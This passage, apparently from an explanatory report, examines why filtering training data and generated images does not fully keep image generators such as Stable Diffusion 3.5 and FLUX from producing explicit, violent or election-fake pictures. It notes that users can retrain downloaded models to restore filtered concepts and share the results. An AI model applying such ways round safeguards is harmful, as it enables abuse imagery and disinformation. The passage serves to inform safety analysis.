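But Konovalova and colleagues note that neither filtering the training data nor filtering the finished pictures fully prevents harmful content. Suppose 10 million of a billion training pictures are sexually explicit and a classifier catches 99 percent of them. The 100,000 it misses may be plenty for a large model to learn from. A stricter classifier would miss fewer but would also discard more paintings, medical pictures and beach photographs, so the model might draw people less well.

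Stability AI filtered sexually explicit images out of the training data for the predecessor of Stable Diffusion 3.5. When the SHIFT study ran Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1-schnell without steering, Stable Diffusion 3.5 produced fewer than half as many nudity detections. This is suggestive evidence at best that filtering helps, because the models differ in many other ways. In the SafeDIG study, which also counted violence and other categories, the unprotected Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large had a higher share of flagged pictures than FLUX.1-dev. Removing one kind of picture from the training data shouldn't be expected to stop a model from producing other harmful kinds.

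A model can also combine things it learned separately. If it has seen cats and people with glasses, it can probably draw a cat wearing glasses, even if no training picture shows one. This makes filtering the training pictures a poor defence against election fakes, because a ballot box, a government seal and a typed memo are all harmless on their own.

Filtering also can't stop users from teaching the model something new. People made the variants that Hawkins and colleagues counted by retraining downloaded models on pictures they chose. Adding a missing concept this way takes more work than switching off a filter, because the user has to find the pictures and train the model on them. But once one person has done that and shared the result, others can download it.
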